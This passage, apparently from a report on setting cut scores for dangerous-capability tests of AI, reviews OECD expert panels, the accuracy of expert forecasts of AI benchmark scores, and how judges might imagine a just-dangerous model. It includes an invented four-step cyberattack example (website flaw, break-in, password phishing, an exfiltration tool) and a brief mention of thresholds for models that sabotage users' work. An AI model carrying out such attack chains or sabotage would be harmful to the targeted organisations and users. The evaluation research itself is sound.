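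The experts behind the 80% figure disagreed a lot, however. Their individual averages in 2021 ranged from 46% to 100%. Two-thirds of them agreed on 48 of the 57 questions when a hesitant 75% counted as much as a confident 100%, but on only 30 when the OECD gave hesitant answers less weight.

One disputed question showed a short newspaper article with two bar charts ranking ten countries, and asked the test-taker to name two countries whose values fell within a certain range. According to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, the experts agreed that AI still had difficulty with charts. The optimists thought a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the year. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet handle arithmetic word problems together with graphs and images, and that building one would take breakthroughs as well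 as money. Both groups could have been right, because the optimists were judging a system trained for the task and the pessimists were judging a general one.

### Why the numeracy rating fell

Between the two panels, AI's rated numeracy fell by 14 percentage points. It fell by 35 points on the hardest questions, though there were only six of them. Nobody thought AI had become worse at arithmetic, and the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* calls the decline "implausible".

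The six experts who served on both panels help to explain it. The table shows their average numeracy ratings, without the maybes.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |

Rus gave lower ratings in 2021 because he imagined and rated a more general system, one that could handle such tasks as flexibly as a person, not because he had lost confidence in AI. His literacy ratings fell for the same reason.

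The other five experts' average rose from 56% to about 80%. With Rus included, the average rose only from 58% to 67%, so his new interpretation lowered the later average by about 11 points. If one judge on an Angoff panel of 12 changed interpretation as drastically, the cut score for a 40-task test would fall by more than two tasks.

Rus can't account for the whole decline, because the majority ratings of the six returning experts still rose, for example from 54% to 93% on questions of medium difficulty. The full panel's result fell because the new members were more pessimistic than the people they replaced. Of the 15 experts who eventually rated numeracy, five had averages of 20% or less and four of 80% or more. Opinion was so divided that a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

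The experts were also split partly because they imagined different systems. The numeracy questions contained more images, tables and maps than the literacy questions, so it mattered more whether one system had to handle them all. Some experts treated each question as a separate problem, despite the instructions. Others imagined a system with general mathematical reasoning that would also solve similar questions outside the test.

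For example, one question about a saleswoman's travel log required multiplying the miles driven by a rate and adding a fixed daily allowance. Experts who thought a team could train a system on similar tables gave high ratings. Others accepted that this might work for that question but doubted that the same system could solve the rest of the test, so they gave low ratings.

When the panel discussed how to build a system for the whole test, the experts' designs matched their ratings. An optimist proposed a program that would recognize each question's type and pass the question to a specialized system. An expert with middling ratings wanted to combine separate components for language, images, analogies and problem-solving. Some pessimists were thinking of a single system that learned from text and images together, a technique still at an early stage.

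The OECD suggests that the ratings may also have fallen because the first panel guessed too high in 2016, when there was little research on AI and everyday numeracy problems. Part of the fall would then be a correction, but the ratings alone can't show how much.

The experts were surer of their answers on the numeracy test, where they disagreed more. Only 12% of the numeracy ratings were "maybe" or "don't know", compared with 20% in literacy. Asking judges how confident they are won't reveal a misunderstanding of the system, because a judge with a clear but unusual idea of it will feel no doubt.

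### A second numeracy panel

In September 2022, the OECD asked four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning to rate the numeracy questions again, with revised instructions. They received nine example questions and an explanation of the skills the test was meant to measure. Before rating anything, they had to describe one system that could take the whole test. The imaginary budget grew from $1 million to that of a major commercial AI project. They could also assume that a question had been reformatted to remove trivial obstacles, such as having to click on an answer.

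The specialists found these instructions clear and no longer disagreed about how general the system should be. Yet one gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ratings, and two were in between.

This time the specialists disagreed about dates. In the nine months since the first panel, companies had released several language models for quantitative problems, including Google's Minerva. Three of the four specialists thought progress was now so fast that a year of development would probably produce a system that could pass the test. The fourth agreed but rated AI as it stood that month. The OECD describes this as "quantitative disagreement, qualitative agreement".

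The year of preparation was included because nobody had built a system for the test, but in a fast-moving field it turned a question about current AI into a forecast. A rating instruction for a danger test could have the same problem if it allowed a misuser "a year to adapt the model" without specifying whether new techniques might arrive during that year.

### Comparison with real models

The OECD later tested real models on questions from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), its test for 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions. GPT-4 solved 85% and 84%. Both models beat the average student in these subjects, but not in mathematics. In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of the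 mathematics questions in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%.

These questions differ from those in the adult survey, but comparing AI with people on each test gives a rough check of the panel's ratings. The 2021 panel rated AI well above the average adult in literacy (80% against 50%), and GPT-3.5 beat the average student in reading. The panel also rated AI above the average adult in numeracy (66% against 57%), but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored below the average student in mathematics. The experts may have been too optimistic about numeracy, or they may have been right that a year's work on this particular test would make the difference, since the OECD tested general-purpose models that nobody had adapted.

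The science ratings can be compared more directly with an AI's results. In 2022, 12 of the OECD's regular experts rated 20 PISA science questions, and then 33 new experts rated the same questions without discussion. GPT-3.5 attempted 16 of these questions and solved 12. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of the 12 it solved and 47% to the other. They had rated two of the four it failed at 55% and 62%, and the other two below 50%.

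The OECD concludes that experts can correctly assess what current AI can do, but the evidence for this is thin. If a rating above 50% counts as predicting success, the experts were right on 13 of the 16 questions. Someone who predicted success on every question would have been right on 12.

The experts' average rating was closer to the truth. It was 61% across all 20 questions, and GPT-3.5 solved 75% of the 16 it attempted. Used as Angoff ratings, the experts' answers would have predicted a somewhat low score, whereas exam judges have more often predicted scores that were too high. But the comparison is loose, because the experts were rating their confidence in an adapted system, not the success rate of an ordinary chatbot.

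The science study also tested whether a larger panel helps. The 33 new experts rated AI 5 to 11 points lower than the regular experts did, with the largest gap on the hardest questions. Recruiting them was expensive. The OECD contacted 189 computer scientists, of whom 63 expressed interest and 33 finished. Payment was an important incentive. The OECD decided to rely on small groups of familiar experts in future, which makes the work manageable, but any mistakes those experts share will persist from one exercise to the next.

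### What the panels expected by 2026

Only three members of the 2016 panel also predicted how AI would do in 2026. They expected it to solve 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. These three had been the most skeptical about numeracy, and their 40% was lower than the whole panel's rating of AI in 2016. In 2021 all 11 experts made predictions. Most expected AI to solve every question in both subjects by 2026, and the four numeracy specialists agreed.

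No current model appears to have a published result on the adult survey. But the best models of December 2026 do research-level mathematics, and they can easily read a short article or work out a travel allowance. For questions in words and numbers, the 2021 forecast looks right and the 2016 forecast looks much too low.

The forecast was most likely to fail on questions with images. *PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 122 PISA questions that can't be answered without looking at a picture. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 71% of them in English. On questions about space and geometry, error rates ranged from 50% to 79%. These results suggest that the pessimists of 2021 had reason to worry about graphs and images, which still caused errors after language models had become very good at reading text. Newer models are much stronger, so the results don't show that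 the forecast was wrong.

The later forecast had the advantage of five more years of evidence and a shorter horizon. Experts told the OECD they were used to thinking three to five years ahead because grant applications require it. The later forecast also came from the whole panel instead of its three most skeptical members.

### Writing a better rating instruction

The most important lesson for an Angoff panel is to specify one system for all tasks. "Current AI" was too vague, and asking for "one system" was not enough, because some experts took it to mean a machine with general mathematical ability. The instruction proposed earlier for a cyber test is more specific because it describes the model and specifies the setup.

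Judges can misunderstand the just-dangerous model in two ways that raise the cut score, so a dangerous model could count as safe. If a judge imagines a model with unlimited general ability, the ratings will describe a far stronger model than intended. If a judge imagines a different specialized system for each task, the ratings will also be too high, because no single just-dangerous model would have all those specialties. The same kind of misunderstanding lowered Rus's ratings instead, because he was rating whether current AI had reached a demanding standard of generality.

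Judges should write a short description of the model they have in mind before they rate anything, as the four specialists did. The organizers can then compare the descriptions and settle any differences. They have to do this before the first round, because none of the 11 experts in 2021 changed their ratings after learning why they disagreed. It would also help to ask a practice question, which every judge should answer the same way, about whether it counts as success if a model could solve a task only with a tool built specially for that task.

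The instruction should also name a date, so that judges don't have to guess what researchers will discover next year. It could say that testers may use any technique published by the day the panel meets, and may spend a fixed amount of money and staff time applying it.

Raters need to report their probability and their confidence separately, so under the cyber instruction they give a range next to each estimate. "Don't know" is worth keeping as an option if the organizers follow up on those answers instead of silently leaving them out.

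The organizers should look for obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to measure. One numeracy question asked test-takers to count bottles in a picture. The experts in 2016 gave AI their lowest rating on it because packaging hid many of the bottles and machines couldn't recognize them, though the counting itself was easy. A model may likewise fail a hacking task because of an awkward login window. If a misuser could click through the window for the model, the test should provide the same help, and the organizers should tell the judges about it.

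### What the exercise did well

Outsiders can work out why the numeracy rating fell because the OECD kept and published so much detail. It named the experts, gave their individual averages and asked them to explain every rating in writing. It brought back six people from the first panel. Without them, it would have been hard to tell whether the experts or AI had changed. It tried several ways of combining the ratings and reported how the results differed. When the experts disagreed sharply about numeracy, it revised the instructions and ran another panel. It also called the reported decline implausible.

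Reports that cite the headline figure can still leave out the detail. The OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies*, written for a later round of the adult survey, repeats that experts judged AI able to answer around 80% of the literacy questions. It doesn't mention the imaginary year of development or that individual experts' averages ranged from 46% to 100%. People could also quote an Angoff cut score without its conditions, so developers should describe the test setup next to the number wherever they report it.

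The OECD has since changed its approach. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that in 2025 the organisation introduced five-level scales for nine areas of ability, such as language and creativity. The scales start from the results of real AI systems on technical tests, and 30 experts helped link those results to human abilities.

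## How well experts have predicted AI results on tests and tasks

The OECD's experts had to rate AI as it might be after a year's development, so part of their job was forecasting. Judging which tasks an existing model can do is a different skill from predicting when future models will reach a certain score. An Angoff rating is closer to the first skill, because it doesn't depend on when a just-dangerous model arrives. Most of the evidence is about the second, though, because forecasts of test scores are easy to collect and check.

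### Guessing what GPT-4 could do

A web game by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), tests the first skill. Players saw 28 questions, including the capital of France, an integral, some crossword clues and the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. For each one they gave the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, would answer correctly. The game scored them by log-loss:

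log-loss = −ln(probability the player gave to what happened)

A lower loss is better, and a player who answers 50% every time scores 0.69. Carlini's results page lists the average loss on each question. The average over all 28 questions is 1.40, about twice the loss from always answering 50%. Players averaged better than 0.69 on only two questions, the ones about the capital of France and the integral.

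The players may still have known a good deal about GPT-4, because log-loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Someone who gives 0.1% to the actual outcome loses 6.9 on that question. A player who was always 99.9% sure and was right on 80% of the questions would average 1.38, almost the same as the real figure. The averages can't distinguish this player from a badly informed one, or show whether players overestimated or underestimated GPT-4.

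Exam judges tend to make the opposite error from Carlini's overconfident players and give ratings too close to the middle. Part of the reason may be that studies of exam panels usually average over many judges, which hides individual extremes. Carlini's players were also untrained visitors to a website, predicting a single model. An Angoff judge who pictures 100 different models has more reason to avoid 0% and 100%. If judges on a danger test were overconfident too, they might write 5% for each of 20 hard tasks that a just-dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing. The cut score would then be 1 instead of 4.

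### What people conclude from a model's answers

Most judges' knowledge of AI comes from watching models succeed and fail, so their ratings depend on what they infer from those results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences with an online survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, on questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

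When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimates. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would change them. It predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

Vafa and colleagues used the same predictor to simulate what people would come to believe about eight real models. If a simulated user relied on a model whenever it seemed more likely than not to be right, those beliefs fitted GPT-4 best. If the user demanded 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best model scored 0.392. They conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models, but with so small a gap the evidence is slight.

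The examples of individual mistakes are more convincing. A Llama model correctly tracked which players held which positions in a soccer match, then failed on a puzzle with nearly the same wording. It also worked out an economic quantity, then got basic arithmetic wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second one right.

These models are long out of date, and the respondents were members of the public who saw one answer at a time. Angoff judges should do better after studying several full records of attempts. The organizers could include a record in which a model solves a hard practice task and then fails one that looks easier, so that judges don't treat every success as proof of a general skill.

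### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A security specialist's sense of which hacking tasks are hard for people helps an Angoff panel set a cut score for AI models only if the same tasks are hard for the models.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked the questions in six test collections by difficulty, fitting the Rasch model to the results of thousands of language models instead of human candidates. They compared these difficulties with human measures such as school grade, the number of reasoning steps and experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 in one mathematics collection and −0.08 in another.

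None of these measures records how people did on the questions, so the study may understate the overlap. Studies that use people's results find a closer relationship. *HUME* (2025) compared human and model scores on 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. But *HUME* compared whole tasks, each with many items, and agreement on single items could be weaker.

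Exam judges' ratings typically correlate at about 0.6 with how hard people find the questions. If the correlation between human and model difficulty were also 0.5 for single items, and the ratings were related to model difficulty only through human difficulty, their expected correlation with model difficulty would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Judges who have watched models work should be able to do better.

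Word puzzles that are easy for people can be very hard for language models. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found some everyday words, such as "data" and "papa", that the models missed more than 92% of the time. Puzzle difficulty was also more similar between models than between any model and people, although the study measured these two similarities at different levels of detail.

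The newest results include errors in the other direction, where a model solves items that people find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave models 200 Dutch word puzzles and compared their answers with three human attempts at each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 47% of the puzzles that people got right all three times and 18% of those that people always missed, so human difficulty was a fair guide to its performance. But GPT-5.6 Sol, on its maximum setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people always missed. The researchers reviewed these puzzles by hand and found no single explanation.

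Exam judges tend to give lower ratings to questions they can't answer themselves, which would have been a poor way to predict GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model can do whatever people find simple. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image and to recover from basic errors during longer tasks. Difficulty recovering from errors could matter a great deal on a long hacking task.

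Asking language models to judge difficulty may not help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with one another about which questions students would find hard, but not more with students' real results. The models had trouble setting aside their own knowledge to imagine a struggling student. The study didn't examine whether models are better at predicting other models' results.

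### Forecasts of future scores

Early forecasts of language models' scores were far too low on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The real scores lay near the top of the forecasters' predicted ranges. Some forecasters then improved. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), its author's July 2022 predictions for June 2023 were well calibrated, as were those on the forecasting site Metaculus.

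The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, held a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other global risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities the participants gave to four results that AI later achieved.

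| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A good forecast can still miss one unlikely result. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they aren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. The participants expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across the tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but taking the median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

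The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* used a test closer to those for dangerous capabilities. It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments on viruses. Most thought AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test after 2030. According to the study, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

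The difficulty of forecasting does not easily explain an error of five years or more about an event that was only months away. Many of these experts probably didn't know what AI models could already do, and experts like them would be natural choices for a panel on biological weapons.

Since June 2025, the Institute has also run monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and others (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving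 five and the 2026 forecast meant solving about two.

The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 were also low. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

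A different group did better on short-term forecasts. For the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted what the best AI scores on five tests would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as fairly junior, with unusually high expectations of AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts, and those above, with the actual results.

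| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: match the best team | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 |
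| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Their largest error was on Cybench, the test most like a dangerous-capability test. Based on the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI suggests they relied on an impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

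The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median probability of a rise from low to medium was 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both rose. The median was 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to go from medium to high, which also happened. Many forecasters had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats.

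Forecasters have also been overconfident. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 questions for which Metaculus had published a middle range, meant to contain the answer half the time, and 14 of the answers fell outside it. The plausible ranges that Angoff judges write next to their ratings could easily be too narrow too.

### Forecasts that expected too much

The AI Digest's forecasters were seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, missed by more on the same test. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that real progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

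A more important exception concerns practical help in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the language models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand what share of novices would finish all three tasks, and reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

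| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone's median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial can't show that the models made novices worse. But a success rate near 27% would have been easy to detect. The virologists were also far too optimistic about the novices without AI, so they may have forgotten how difficult their routine work is for a beginner. Because there were only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

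The findings of the two biology studies are compatible because the tasks differed. The model gave written advice in the virology test, whereas a beginner had to carry out the work by hand in the trial. Experts could underestimate results on the test and still overestimate results in the trial.

### The record in late 2026

The latest broad review, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and events they had promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low.

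Forecasters with good records have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters, predicted that by December the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. A month later, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) put the figure at about 12 hours and gave Cotra's new guess for December as more than 100. The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that two successive generations of models beat its author's expectations.

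Cotra had also made predictions about particular tasks, which is closer to what an Angoff judge does. In each of five areas, Cotra named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that it had about a 20% chance of managing. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked these predictions in August. AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in making short videos and organizing events. It had solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, but Cotra knew of no system that could plan a wedding by itself and wasn't sure whether any could plan a child's birthday party.

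Experts' recent errors have mostly been underestimates, and the largest have been on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, programming and hacking. Forecasts of messier work have been closer to the truth or too high. Dangerous-capability tests contain many computer-checkable tasks because these are easy to score, but the harm the tests are meant to warn about usually requires some messier work.

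### How these errors would move a cut score

A judge who underestimates today's models can still set the right cut score. Suppose a test has 40 tasks, the best current model solves 16, and a just-dangerous model would solve 24. A judge who thinks the current model solves only 8 can still arrive at 24 by working from the written description of a just-dangerous model. The judge will merely overestimate how far the current model is from the cut score.

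An error about how many tasks current models solve does affect the cut score if judges use those models as their starting point. Suppose the current model solves 16 tasks and a just-dangerous model would solve 24, and judges correctly believe that the difference is eight. If they think the current model solves 8, they will set a cut score of 16, and the current model will already count as dangerous. If they think it solves 22, they will set a cut score of 30, and a just-dangerous model will count as safe. Describing the just-dangerous model as "clearly more capable than today's best model" encourages judges to reason this way, so it is better to describe what it can do.

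Judges may also be wrong about a whole type of task, whichever model they have in mind. A specialist who believes that AI is poor at finding flaws in source code, because people find it difficult, will rate the just-dangerous model too low on every such task, which makes the cut score too low. It is more dangerous to assume that a model never fails at simple steps, because this raises the ratings on long tasks and therefore the cut score.

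When a threshold concerns how much a model helps people, judges who overestimate that help can also set the cut score too low. Suppose a model crosses the threshold once a quarter of novices can complete the three laboratory tasks with its help. Before the trial, the median forecaster would have thought that mid-2025 models already met this description, and as a judge would have based the ratings on models of about that ability. The trial suggests that a model would need to be considerably better to cross the threshold, and such a model would probably score higher on a written biology test. The panel's cut score would then be too low for the threshold as worded. Judges who underestimated how much models help novices would set it too high.

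Errors in forecasting when AI will reach a given score don't change the panel's ratings, but they can make the panel meet too late. A developer who trusted the median forecast for the virology test might have planned to choose a cut score in 2028, three years after a model matched the best team.

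## Whether experts can imagine a just-dangerous model

Judges who set a cut score before a just-dangerous model exists have to imagine one. Exam judges also imagine borderline candidates, but they have usually met similar people. Judges for a dangerous-capability test have less experience to draw on, and they also have to work out how performance on the test relates to events outside it.

### Why the model is hard to picture

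Teachers who rate questions for a borderline pupil have probably taught dozens of such pupils, but judges on a dangerous-capability test may never have used a just-dangerous model. Those who have may not know it, because nobody has established which model was the first to reach the threshold. Even familiarity wouldn't guarantee good ratings, since the science teachers in Impara and Plake's study misjudged how their own borderline pupils would do.

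Predictions of a model's score can depend heavily on knowing which model it is. Lorenz and Fritz (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026) asked panels of language models to predict an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, given the other systems' scores. On Cybench and CyberGym, the predictions correlated with the real scores at above 0.9 when the panels knew which systems they were rating. Without any names or descriptions, the correlation fell below zero, and describing the benchmark alone hardly helped. The largest error on CyberGym was for a system that outscored all the others. Human experts might do better, and an Angoff judge would at least have a written description of the model, but that description would have to supply nearly everything the judge could otherwise have known from the model's name.

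The standard is also harder to apply than a dental exam's, where the syllabus defines both what a competent dentist should know and what the questions cover. Capability thresholds describe what a model would let somebody do. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance to novice actors", meaning help they couldn't otherwise get and that enables them to create known biological threats. The tests in that paper cover tacit laboratory knowledge, mistakes in protocols, failed experiments and attack planning. A judge would first have to work out what a model must be able to do to give a novice that help, and then how well such a model would score on these tests. The link between written tests and laboratory work can also be weaker than experts expect, as the 2025 trial with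 novices showed.

Experts may also disagree about which part of an attack is hard. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes trying to set thresholds at Anthropic for models that might sabotage their users' work. One view was that the hard part of a large attack is waiting for the right moment, while another stressed predicting what will look suspicious. Judges who hold these two views would rate the same tasks differently, even if they agreed on everything else.

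*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants said that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both attacks and AI, which few people have. Putting both kinds of expert on a panel helps only if they share what they know. Suppose a security specialist knows that an attack requires finding flaws in unfamiliar code, and a model tester knows that models that can do this solve a certain task 60% of the time. The specialist doesn't know how such models do on the task and writes 10%. The tester assumes the attack requires less skill and writes 30%. The average is 20%, although together they know that the answer is 60%.

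One solution is for security specialists to write down the abilities an attack requires, and for model testers to then estimate how a model with those abilities would do on each task. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to become more widespread, which would reduce this problem.

### Four tasks and three models

AI models have uneven abilities, so two very different models could both be just dangerous. Take an invented test on which a model tries each of four tasks once:

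1. Find a flaw in a company's website.
2. Use the flaw to break in.
3. Trick an employee into giving away a password.
4. Build a tool that gets stolen data past the company's filters.

An attacker can get in through the website, which takes tasks 1 and 2, or with a password, which takes only task 3. Both routes also require the tool, but the attacker can test versions of it in private and might make 30 attempts.

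Suppose policymakers would consider models A and B just dangerous. The table also shows an imaginary average of the two and a model C that never manages to build the tool.

| | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Task 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| **Expected score** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.7** |
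| Chance of scoring at least 2 | 84% | 84% | 69% | 97% |
| Chance that an attack works | 79% | 90% | 63% | 0% |

(The last two rows assume that success on one task doesn't affect the others. The attack figures allow one try at each way in and 30 at the tool.)

A judge who pictures a mixture of such models, as the rating instruction for the cyber test asks, should write 50% for every task. No real model in the example succeeds half the time on every task, and a model that did would be less dangerous than A or B. The resulting cut score of 2 is still the expected score of both, because the average success rates on the tasks sum to the average total score for any mixture of models.

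The cut score can also hide large disagreements between judges. If half the judges picture model A and the other half picture model B, the two groups' ratings will differ by 80 percentage points on every task. Each judge's total will still be 2, so the standard error of the cut score will be zero. Organizers would notice the problem only by looking at the ratings for individual tasks.

Models A and B have the same expected score only because two of the tasks suit each of them. Suppose the organizers replace task 3 with a third software task, on which A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%. A's expected score rises to 2.8 and B's falls to 1.2, so their average is still 2, and so is the cut score. Model B is as dangerous as before, but it now reaches the cut score only about 25% of the time. A cautious panel could estimate a total for each type of just-dangerous model it can think of and use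 the lowest as the cut score, though this would cause more false alarms.

Model C causes the opposite error. It can get into the company by either route, but its attacks fail unless the attacker already has the tool. It still reaches the cut score more often than A or B. Raising the cut score to 3 doesn't help, because C would reach that score 73% of the time and the two dangerous models only 16%. Any useful cut score on the total that catches A and B will catch C even more often.

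A rule based on the steps of the attack would separate them. It could count a model as dangerous if it can build the tool within 30 attempts and can also get in by at least one route. Murray, Quarks and colleagues use this kind of structure in their models of cyberattacks. When an attack requires every step, they multiply the chances of success, with each chance depending on success at the step before. When either of two independent methods is enough, with chances p and q, the combined chance is

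p + q − pq

These rules are hard to write for real attacks, which have more steps and more ways around each step. Duvenaud's team tried to set thresholds for combinations of hacking, planning and social engineering. The attempt became "a big mess", and the team felt it couldn't defend the results. For most danger tests, a panel can probably justify no more than a total score plus one or two separate rules for essential steps.

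### Reasons to think judges can manage

Judges may not have to imagine a whole model, because they can start from an attack and work out which steps the attacker can't already do and what those steps require. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* gives the example of a software developer who works at a power company or a similar site and wants to attack it. The developer can already program and is already inside the network, so help with programming or researching the target adds little. The developer may need help moving between computers and running malicious code without being noticed, so a judge can concentrate on the tasks that test these abilities.

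*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an individual or very small group trying to cause an epidemic. It identifies three barriers: knowing which virus to use, having the laboratory skills, and planning an attack without getting caught. It expresses the thresholds for the last two as results that a study could measure. A model reaches the laboratory threshold if a randomized trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. It reaches the planning threshold if a panel of experts judges the attack plans made with its help to be satisfactory. These thresholds give judges something much more definite to imagine than "meaningful assistance".

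Working from the steps answers part of the objection. In the four-task example, it would show that a model needs task 4 and either task 3 or both of the first two. But it doesn't provide the ratings. A judge who knows that model A must be good at software still has to guess how it would do at deception, because the attack puts no limit on that ability. Judges may also overlook some routes to harm. The method works best when the test tasks closely resemble the steps of the attack and the organizers have removed tasks that no route requires.

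A model's abilities also tend to rise together, which makes extreme cases like A and B less likely. Jackson and colleagues note, for example, that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If so, just-dangerous models will resemble one another more than A and B do, and judges will have less variety to imagine. Abilities don't always rise together, though, since newer models still do worse than their predecessors on some tasks.

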